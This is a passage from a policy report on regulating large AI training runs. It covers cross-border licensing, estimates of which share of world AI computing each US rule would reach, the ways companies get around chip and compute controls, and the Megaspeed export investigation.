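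A government can also recognise another state's rules without a treaty. American derivatives law covers some trading abroad, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission lets certain foreign firms follow their home country's rules where it finds them comparable. An AI law built this way would still cover American-owned companies abroad, but the Commerce Department would accept a host state's licence in place of an American one. In practice, these companies would need an American licence only where the host state had no comparable rule.

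**Certification of whole jurisdictions** would involve many more countries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would judge whether a state's regulation meets minimum standards. National regulators, rather than the organization, would normally license companies and projects, which should make governments less afraid that an international inspector might leak their companies' secrets.

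Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also ban exports of AI chips to those countries, and a state might have to adopt both bans to get its own certificate. Trager and colleagues point out that members would have to act together to avoid imposing the penalty, whereas a group of governments normally has to agree before it can punish a violator.

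The Federal Aviation Administration already judges foreign governments in a similar way. In 2021 it downgraded its rating of Mexico's safety oversight, and Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until the agency restored the rating in 2023. But an aircraft is much easier to identify than AI in a supply chain. A customs officer could not tell whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design a car part. Certification would be more practical if the import ban covered only AI models and services, but the ban would then put less pressure on countries that export mainly physical goods.

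The proposal also excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. A government could therefore move a training run into a military programme, and neither certification nor the trade bans would apply to it.

A treaty could instead set one compute limit for all its members. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would ban training above 10^24 operations. The 32,500 H100s in Johor would reach that limit in less than a day. Even a cluster of 758 H100s, the smallest that exceeds the threshold in the November 2026 chip rule, would reach it in about 39 days at 40% utilisation.

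If states agreed to a shared limit by treaty, it would matter much less whether a run counted as French, Malaysian or American, because each member would stop any run above the limit on its own territory. Members could also agree to cover their own nationals abroad, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to do for individuals. A country outside the treaty could still host a run, so a low limit would work only if nearly every state with a large data centre joined.

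### An American-owned data centre in Britain

Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London, in September 2025. Suppose DeepMind Technologies planned to train a model there with 10^26 operations, and Congress had required American-controlled companies to hold a licence wherever they trained, but accepted a comparable licence from the host state. Britain has no such licence, so Parliament would have to create one before DeepMind could use that option.

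The Commerce Department would then compare the two systems, checking whether British officials could inspect the site, read the usage logs and stop a run, and whether they would share reports of serious incidents. If Commerce accepted the British system, DeepMind would apply only to the British regulator. A British minister would have little reason to use the 1980 blocking statute to forbid compliance, since British officials would be making the decision.

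Different thresholds would be manageable. If Britain required a licence from 10^25 operations, DeepMind would need a British licence for some runs too small to need an American one. If Britain set its threshold at 10^27, a run could exceed the American threshold but not the British one. Commerce would then have no British licence to recognise, and Alphabet would need an American licence for the run.

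A disagreement about a particular model would be harder to deal with. If Britain approved a run that American officials thought dangerous, Washington could keep the finished model off the American market or stop recognising future British licences, but it could not stop the run without undermining the agreement. And if Congress paused all large training runs while Britain went on approving them, American companies could use British licences to escape the pause, unless Congress suspended recognition of those licences at the same time.

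A French company renting chips in the same building would need the British licence too, which would remove the disadvantage that an American ownership rule creates for Google.

Egan recommends treating Britain and Australia as trusted partners in frontier AI through AUKUS, their security partnership with the United States. Britain is therefore a good candidate for a first agreement. Success there would be weak evidence that the same arrangement could work with Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, where Washington might trust the host state's regulator less.

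### Whether agreements need American pressure

Supporters of unilateral reach reply that agreements take too long. Trager and colleagues hoped states could agree on the structure of their system within six months of a global summit, but more than three years after their proposal, no such organisation exists. An American statute could take effect much sooner, at least for companies with assets in the United States.

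They also argue that other governments negotiate because they need chips and cloud services that America controls. Tax law offers a precedent. In 2010 Congress required foreign banks to report their American customers' accounts or lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. Britain signed an agreement on this reporting in 2012, and more than 100 governments followed. Many of the agreements let banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the information to Washington, so host states largely administer a system that began with a broad American claim.

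Pressure and agreement can therefore go together, and the certification plan relies on both. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major states could begin, and that their trade restrictions would push others to join. Egan agrees that the country supplying the world's computing gains influence over the rules for its use, but she concludes that the United States should export more computing to its partners. Restrictions that drive customers to other suppliers reduce the influence that was supposed to bring governments to negotiate.

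American pressure is also weaker against China than against most other countries. Tan writes that the Trump administration regained access to Chinese rare earths partly by suspending new export controls. The controls were therefore useful in a negotiation, but Washington had to give them up, at least temporarily, for something unrelated to AI safety. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it may buy. A threat to withhold chips is weaker against a government that is choosing to buy fewer of them, even if, as Bessent believes, its own chips are years behind.

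### Where the talks stand

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews (2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

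Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". He gave no details of their content or timing, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

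Neither government has publicly proposed a compute limit or a way to divide authority over training runs. Experts interviewed by VOA thought a system for reporting incidents was possible but did not expect the talks to cover comprehensive AI governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each country would first need a domestic system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on. According to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. That would be hard to reconcile with Trump's position.

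America's allies have made more progress on testing models than on regulating their training. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to work together on safety tests, and the government institutes that run the tests belong to an international network. Neither country yet licenses training, and there appear to be no public negotiations on recognising any licences the other might issue.

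## How much of the world's computing capacity each approach reaches

Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim authority over about 76% of the world's computing capacity, through its own territory and through American companies that operate data centres abroad. Newer counts of AI chips suggest a higher share for AI computing capacity, roughly 81% to 86%. Authority over American-designed chips in other countries would raise the share to 90% or more.

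### How the 76% estimate works

Richardson and colleagues first asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", and checked the results by hand. When Perplexity found nothing clear for a country, they searched Google and industry databases. By the time they stopped in the third quarter of 2024, they had 775 projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. Few projects have public chip counts, so they used investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity.

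| Operator | Projects | Value | AI projects | AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company from the host state | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies' share of value is much larger than their share of projects because their data centres tend to be expensive. To get a worldwide figure, Richardson and colleagues started from the 54% of capacity inside the United States, an estimate by the market research firm Synergy Research Group. They then added the American-operated part of the remaining 46%:

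0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

With the 56% figure for AI projects, the total is about 80%.

### Missing operators and other weaknesses

The 76% figure treats every project without a known operator as non-American. If those projects resemble the others, American companies operate 48 of every 64 dollars, or 75%, and the total becomes:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.75) = 0.885

The AI projects give almost the same result. If American companies operated all the unidentified projects, the total would be about 93%, so the missing operators alone leave a range of 76% to 93%. The 75% share is probably somewhat too high, because a news report is more likely to name Amazon or Microsoft than a small local company.

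Richardson and colleagues warn that their total could be too high, because China publishes little about its data centres and American companies probably operate few of them. The total could also be too low, because searching for "sovereign" projects may have turned up more government-backed local ones and fewer of the ordinary commercial sites that American cloud companies build.

The dataset includes planned projects, some of which may never open. About 12% of the projects had reported setbacks such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers. Investment value is also an imperfect measure of capacity, because construction costs vary between countries and large buyers get discounts.

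The two figures in the calculation cover somewhat different sets of facilities. Synergy's 54% is a share of hyperscale capacity, meaning the very large data centres of companies such as Amazon and Google, while the 775 projects include government clouds and university supercomputers.

The operator of a data centre may also not own its chips. If Washington ordered an American operator to cut off a customer, a Saudi owner of the chips could replace the operator. Richardson and colleagues measure how often the United States would have a company to give orders to, which is useful for assessing a cloud-provider rule, but they don't measure how much training American developers do.

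Much of this capacity can't train a frontier model, which is the most serious problem for a training-compute rule. Ordinary data centres store files and run websites, often without any AI chips.

### Where the AI chips are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, counts AI chips directly, relying mainly on customs records. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most chips appear in trade data when they leave.

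The American share was between 60% and 63% each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that summarises Epoch's data.

An earlier count of individual clusters gave a similar result. As of May 2025, about three-quarters of cluster performance was in the United States and 15% was in China, according to Epoch AI. The count grew out of *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese data as a lower bound because the count includes only systems that researchers could verify.

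Counting data centres would give a very different picture. La Nación's *Estos son los países que más albergan centros de datos de inteligencia* cites Stanford University figures of 523 data centres in Britain and only 449 in China, along with Stanford's warning that such counts do not show computing power. Epoch AI also tracks large AI sites through satellite images and building permits. That database covers about 45% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%, and Epoch acknowledges that most of the sites are American, so it can't yet show how capacity divides between countries.

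The customs figures allow a better version of the 76% estimate. If 72% of AI computing is in the United States and 10% in China, 18% is elsewhere. Suppose American companies operate none of the Chinese capacity and between 48% and 75% of the rest:

- low: 72 + (18 × 0.48) ≈ 81%
- high: 72 + (18 × 0.75) ≈ 86%

Covering American operators abroad would therefore add 9 to 14 percentage points to the reach of a territorial rule, compared with 22 in the original calculation. The increase is smaller because more of the AI hardware is already in the United States.

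The operators' shares are the weak point because they still come from 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, companies bought more than four-fifths of today's capacity after Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data, although some of it went into projects already recorded in that data as planned.

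New sites in the Gulf could shift the distribution, but probably not by much. Egan describes a May 2025 agreement that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If they were all B200s, a year's imports would equal about 1.1 million H100s. By comparison, the chip company Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s to Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

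### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google, the largest owner, held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a world total of about 20 million.

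The full American share is higher, at least 77%, because the five companies exclude xAI and CoreWeave, an American cloud company. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave probably had more than xAI, which had about 3%. Chinese companies officially owned just over 5%. Smuggled chips would add about 3 percentage points to that by Epoch's middle estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, or 8 points by its highest.

These data don't record where the chips are. Epoch notes that large American companies often build abroad, but no published count shows how much of their capacity is in other countries. An ownership rule would add that capacity to what a territorial rule reaches, so the rough estimate based on operators is the best evidence for now.

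Ownership of chips also differs from ownership of the developer using them. Epoch attributes rented chips to the cloud company, so servers that a French laboratory rents from Microsoft count as American. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips, but a rule based on ownership of the developer would cover them wherever they rented.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures for five leading developers at the end of 2025, all of them American-owned:

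| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million, or 31% of the world's AI computing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower world total of 17.1 million, which would raise the share to 36%. An ownership rule would cover all of this capacity, including any part abroad. Google DeepMind used about a third of what Google owned, and the rest served cloud customers and Google's other products.

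Even these figures overstate the computing used for training, because they include research experiments and answering users' requests. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between R&D and serving users.

The reach of a cloud-provider rule depends on how much computing capacity American companies rent out. OpenAI and Anthropic alone use about 15% of the world's capacity, nearly all of it rented from American cloud companies. The total rented out is unknown because Google, Microsoft and Amazon don't disclose how they divide their chips between customers and their own products.

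### American-designed chips

Control over chips has the widest potential reach. Richardson and colleagues found that every AI project for which they had chip information used American-designed graphics processors. But most projects in the dataset published no chip details, and those that did may have wanted to advertise Nvidia hardware.

Sales data support the finding. Stanford HAI attributes more than 60% of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia and much of the rest to Google and Amazon. Epoch's figure of just over 5% for Chinese companies includes all the chips made by Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and the chips those companies bought from Nvidia and AMD. American designs must therefore account for about 95% of the computing power in Epoch's count, which omits smaller Chinese chipmakers. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

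A chip rule that applied only abroad, as current export controls do, would cover roughly the 18% of capacity outside both the United States and China. Including American-designed chips in China would raise that to about 23%, but American officials have little practical power over chips already there. A chip rule and a territorial rule together would therefore cover about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity in practice and 95% on paper.

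Chinese developers also use chips outside China, where an American rule would be easier to enforce. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China can use the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s this year, including 1 million through foreign cloud services, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute expects the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million through foreign clouds, so the rented share would rise from about 22% to 32%. BIS's November 2026 rule covers only part of this rented capacity.

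Other estimates of China's total are lower. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent calculations that both came to about 2.8 million, one based on the supply of chips and the other on the computing Chinese models require. ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten, mainly because of smuggling and remote use.

### What these shares mean for a single training run

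A rule that covered 90% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 would have left the equivalent of about 2 million H100s uncovered. The 90-day run of 10^26 operations in the earlier example needs 32,500 H100s, less than 0.2% of the world total. The uncovered chips could therefore perform about 60 such runs at once, if their owners could group them into large enough clusters and had no other use for them.

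High coverage means more when the threshold is higher. At 10^27 operations, the same chips could support only about six 90-day runs, each needing 325,000 H100s working together. Few sites outside the United States are that large. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI site, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Estimated reach by approach

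Most of the figures below are calculated from the estimates above. The rows overlap, so adding them would count some chips more than once. An agreement in which the United States and China each regulated training on their own soil would cover about as much capacity as a US rule covering both American territory and American operators.

| Approach | Share of world capacity | Date of data | Main uncertainty |
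|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial rule | 72% of AI computing | 2022 to mid-2026 | Chips that move after import |
| Territory plus American operators abroad, original estimate | 76%, or 80% with the AI figure; up to 93% | Late 2024 and 2025 | Operators missing for 36% of value |
| Territory plus American operators abroad, with newer chip data | 81–86% of AI computing | 2024 to mid-2026 | Operators' shares are two years old |
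| Ownership rule | At least 31–36%, used by five developers | End of 2025 | Other American companies' use; part is not training |
| Cloud-provider rule | At least 15%; no more than 81–86% | 2024 to mid-2026 | Split between rented and internal use |
| Chip rule for foreign sites only | 18%, or 23% with American-designed chips in China | End of 2025 to mid-2026 | Chinese capacity and smuggling |
| Territorial rule plus chip rule | 90%, or 95% with American-designed chips in China | End of 2025 to mid-2026 | Chinese capacity and smuggling |
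| Agreement between the United States and China | 82% | 2022 to mid-2026 | Undisclosed Chinese capacity |
| Market-access condition | No estimate in terms of capacity | None | Depends on which developers sell to Americans |

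## How training escapes the rule, and whether breaches can be found and punished

Chinese companies have worked around American chip controls for several years, and their methods are the best available evidence of how developers would respond to a training-compute rule. One method is to rent chips abroad that American law stops them from buying, a practice that seems to have been mostly legal until recently.

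### Chips that Chinese companies have rented abroad

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Blackwell is the generation after the H100. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a California server maker, which sold 32 racks of servers for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company. Indosat had already lined up INF Tech as a customer, PC Gamer reports. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal.

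Each rack holds 72 chips, which makes 2,304 in all. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) rates each chip at 36,000 TPP, or 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation over 90 days, they could perform:

2,304 × 2,250 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 operations

That is above the European Union's threshold but only a sixth of 10^26, so an American rule with a threshold of 10^26 would not have covered such a run even if it applied worldwide. The racks' combined TPP is about 83 million, nearly seven times the limit in BIS's November 2026 rule.

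Tencent's reported deal is much larger. Wccftech quotes a Financial Times report that Datasection, a Tokyo cloud company, had won contracts worth more than $1.2 billion from one customer for a significant portion of its 15,000 Blackwell chips, mainly in Japan and Australia. People familiar with the matter identified the customer as Tencent, which dealt with Datasection through a third party. When asked about it, Datasection's chief executive said "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable. If all 15,000 chips were B200s used for one training run, they would reach 10^26 operations in about 90 days.

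In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, was assembling more than $2.5 billion of Nvidia Blackwell systems outside China. It was using Aolani Cloud, a Singaporean provider, and planned to use the capacity for research and for customers worldwide, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance taps cloud loophole to access Nvidia chips* (2026). In a November letter described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell cited other reports that ByteDance and Alibaba had trained models on Nvidia chips abroad. None of these accounts gives the size of a training run.

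Smaller companies have done the same with less money. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes a fund that signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia. One investor said he was told to move fast "before the rules tighten up".

American law appeared to allow most of these rentals at the time, because BIS had advised that providing computing power was outside its rules. BIS now says its 2023 rule already covered data centres that mainly served a Chinese company. If so, Indosat's order may have needed a licence, depending on how much other capacity the site had. Nvidia has since told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*.

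These cases are good evidence that companies will rent computing power to get around a control when the law lets them, but much weaker evidence that they would break a clear prohibition, because most of them weren't subject to one.

### Moving a run to a non-American operator

A foreign developer can avoid a cloud-provider rule by changing supplier. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, Dylan Patel of the consultancy SemiAnalysis called ByteDance a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers. The later report about Aolani Cloud suggests that a customer of that size could buy billions of dollars' worth of capacity from a company with no American parent.

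An ownership rule would still cover an American developer that moved its training to a Japanese operator in Malaysia, but only a chip rule would cover a French developer that did the same.

Congress could deal with this by attaching the duty to the sale of the chips. Nvidia's contract would require the buyer to report any large training run and to put the same term in its contracts with resellers and later owners. Export law already applies to hardware after it is sold. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2025) warns that even an operator that only houses its tenants' servers may be liable for restricted chips in its building. The contract term would not bind owners of chips Nvidia had already sold, so it would take several years to cover most of the capacity abroad.

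### Changing who owns the developer

A change of ownership defeats an ownership rule and can weaken any rule that depends on the customer's nationality. The Chinese server maker Inspur, for example, went on the Entity List in 2023. BIS later listed six of its subsidiaries, some of which had helped the group get around the original listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. Inspur also owns a third of the parent company of Aivres, which sold the servers in the INF Tech deal. That stake is well below the 50% at which BIS's suspended rule on affiliates would apply.

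Whether a rule covers a joint venture can depend on small differences in wording. Suppose Alphabet and a French company each owned half of a new laboratory in Paris and had equal power on its board. Alphabet would be responsible for the laboratory under the Iran sanctions, where the test is ownership of at least 50%, but not under the outbound-investment rules, where it is more than 50%.

A control test that includes vetoes and dominant minority stakes would cover more of these structures, but it would not stop a company from reorganising just before a large training run. Congress could add a look-back period, so that a developer still counted as American-controlled for two years after its parent sold down its stake. It could also attach the duties to the model, so that if Alphabet spun out DeepMind with a half-trained version of Gemini, the new company would have to meet the same conditions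 to finish training it. Neither provision would affect a laboratory that left with only its staff and started again, and after two years there would be little reason to treat it as American.

### Dividing a run among providers

A developer can split a training run into stages at different providers without any new technology. Developers already save regular copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a hardware failure. A French company could train for 30 days on 32,500 H100s from one provider, copy the checkpoint to a second provider for another 30 days, and finish at a third.

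If a developer split a run of 10^26 operations equally among three providers, each would supply about 3.3 × 10^25. No provider would see the run reach 10^26, or even the 50% level at which Egan and Heim suggest a first warning. A territorial rule that counted only chips in the United States would have a similar problem if just one of the three providers were in Texas.

The remedy for split training runs is to add up their computation in one place. Providers could report every customer that used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commerce Department could combine reports that named the same ultimate parent. Developers would also have to declare a run's total computation, including any part done abroad, before an American provider could supply the next stage. This would catch a customer that used its own name, but one that rented through three seemingly unrelated shell companies would escape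 unless the identity checks found their common owner.

### Training at distant sites simultaneously

A developer might instead use many small sites at once, each too small to attract attention. In ordinary training, the chips combine their results after every step, so developers keep them close together and connect them with very fast links. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites exchange and average their changes. Google DeepMind researchers published the best-known method, DiLoCo, in 2023. A 2025 version cut the required bandwidth about 100-fold in tests on models with billions of parameters.

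Covenant-72B, from early 2026, appears to be the largest training run over the ordinary internet with published results. Volunteers in several places trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Assuming about six operations per parameter per token, that took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, or roughly 1/200 of 10^26. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is about 1,000 times Covenant-72B's total. The newest frontier models probably used even more.

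Spreading training across sites has reduced efficiency modestly. Covenant-72B's participants trained for about 20 minutes between exchanges that took about 70 seconds, so the chips were working around 94% of the time. In an earlier run across three continents, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, the figure was about 83%. At those rates, a run that would take 90 days without pauses would take 95 to 108 days. A model can also learn less from each operation when the sites combine their results less often. Nobody has published a test of these methods near 10^26 operations.

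An easier option for well-funded companies is to connect a few large sites with private fibre. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had linked a data centre in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin to work as a single system. A developer that divided 32,500 H100s among five such sites would have 6,500 at each. The chips at each site would draw about 4.6 megawatts, less than half the 10 megawatts at which BIS guidance recommends a closer look.

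A training law should therefore count all the operations in a run, however many buildings it uses, much as the November rule counts linked data centres together. Power records would be less useful for finding sites this small, but a supplier's sales records would still show who had bought 6,500 chips. Volunteers with a few servers each would be harder to trace, though on current evidence their runs are far below the threshold.

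### Staying below the threshold and improving the model later

A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later use another 2 × 10^25 on post-training. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would cover the model because they count later fine-tuning toward the total.

The arrangement is harder to catch if a second company does the post-training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. The second company here would use 22%, so if an American law copied that test, neither company would have any duties for a model of 1.1 × 10^26 operations. SB 53 avoids this by counting the computation used for the preceding model as well as for the developer's own changes, so the second company would have to count all 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

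Distillation is harder to regulate because much of the small model's ability may come from a large one that someone trained elsewhere. Adding all of the large model's training compute to the small model's total would bring thousands of cheap, low-risk models under the rule. A lower threshold for notification would be more practical. Developers could report models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and officials could test the most capable ones before further post-training. This would partly solve the timing problem with capability tests, since the first version of the model would already exist.

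This gap affects every approach that uses the same threshold, including a worldwide chip rule.

### Bringing a foreign-trained model into the United States

A finished model is much easier to move than the chips that trained it. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on one portable drive. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with drives full of training data and planned to bring the resulting models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025). An American company could train a model in Norway and copy it to servers in Texas the same day.

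This would defeat a territorial rule, and customs officers could do little about it. A market-access condition would also miss a model the company used only internally. Congress could close that gap by applying the condition to anyone who runs a large model on American servers, for any purpose. The company would have to show how much computation the model used and that the training met American conditions.

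The burden of proof could fall on the developer. American customs law already presumes that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. A similar rule could presume that any model that passed certain capability tests was trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless its developer produced the usage logs. Models that anyone can download would remain a problem, because the American company running one may have no access to its developer's records.

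The table shows which approaches would still work in each case if Congress adopted none of these remedies. The chip rule in the table covers large training runs on American-designed chips anywhere in the world.

| Method of avoidance | Territorial rule | Ownership rule | Cloud-provider rule | Chip rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American developer rents from a non-American operator abroad | Escapes | Covered | Escapes | Covered |
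| American parent reduces its stake below a majority | Covered if chips are in the United States | Escapes | Covered if it rents from an American provider | Covered |
| Developer trains in stages at several providers | Escapes if only American chips count | Covered if American-owned | Escapes | Covered if someone adds up the stages |
| Developer stays below the threshold and another company improves the model | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
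| Developer trains abroad and copies the model to American servers | Escapes | Covered if American-owned | Escapes if the provider was not American | Covered |

### The Megaspeed investigation

Better drafting only helps if officials can discover a breach and act on it. The American investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is the most detailed public example of how enforcement works for chips abroad.

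Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. It bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites later reports of deals worth $12 billion. Megaspeed supplied data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that may have served Chinese customers remotely, which was not necessarily illegal. More seriously, it is suspected of sending chips to China.

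The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. That September, American officials visited a data centre belonging to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and found some of the chips still in their boxes. They suspected someone planned to ship the chips on to China but had no firm proof, according to 何's summary of the New York Times' reporting.

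In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). In June Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the case. The New York Times reported that the handover followed contact from Nvidia's lawyers, according to Lau and colleagues, who also note that Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

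When Commerce and Justice published their account of the Megaspeed investigation in November 2026, they announced no charges and did not say which rules the company might have broken. Politicians have sometimes treated the suspicion as settled. A letter from Senator Cotton's office (2025) to the Commerce Secretary called Megaspeed "yet another case of diversion". Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls.

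Singapore's police investigated suspected false declarations over server purchases and found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). They warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue.

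On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, along with six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The others include Speedmatrix and a Singaporean unit of Alibaba, which denies diverting restricted chips. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. BIS did not have to prove that any of them had smuggled anything.

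Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that Megaspeed's listing would have almost no effect on Nvidia's chips. TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan, and the listing lacks Footnote 4, which BIS has used to extend similar listings to foreign-made products. BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS has the better argument for the most advanced chips, because a separate direct product rule already covers them worldwide. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that the missing footnote could still matter for less powerful ones.

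### Proving what a company knew

Many export offences depend on knowledge. In the INF Tech deal, Indosat would have had trouble claiming ignorance under today's rule because it ordered the servers after finding the customer. Aivres could more easily have said it didn't know who would use them.

The November rule makes that defence harder to use, because BIS normally presumes knowledge if a data centre won't say who its customers are. If Datasection gave its supplier the same reply it gave about Tencent, the supplier would probably have to stop the sale or get a licence.

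Under a training rule, an operator's liability would depend on whether it knew how large the run was. Congress could presume that it knew if the customer had booked enough chip-hours for 10^26 operations and the operator had not asked the customer for a licence. On the H100s in the earlier example, that would be 70 million chip-hours. An operator that asked and received a convincing false answer should have a defence, since it cannot read its customer's code.

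### Checking chips and training runs abroad

American agents need the host state's consent for an inspection, and they had Singapore's consent at Megaspeed. Singapore had said in February 2025 that its customs and police would keep working closely with their American counterparts, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore reaffirms compliance with US export laws amid DeepSeek-Nvidia chip diversion concerns* (2025). Malaysia also began checking the report about the engineers with hard drives within a week of its publication.

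This cooperation may not extend to enforcing a training rule. Singapore's police could investigate Megaspeed because false declarations can be an offence under Singaporean law. Training a model without an American licence would not be an offence there unless Singapore passed a similar rule. Host states might also be less willing to help against a French laboratory than against suspected smugglers.

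Remote checks of a chip's location could replace some visits. In one proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply wouldn't prove that a chip is far away, because ordinary network delays could cause it, but officials could use it to decide which site to visit. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia now plans to require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

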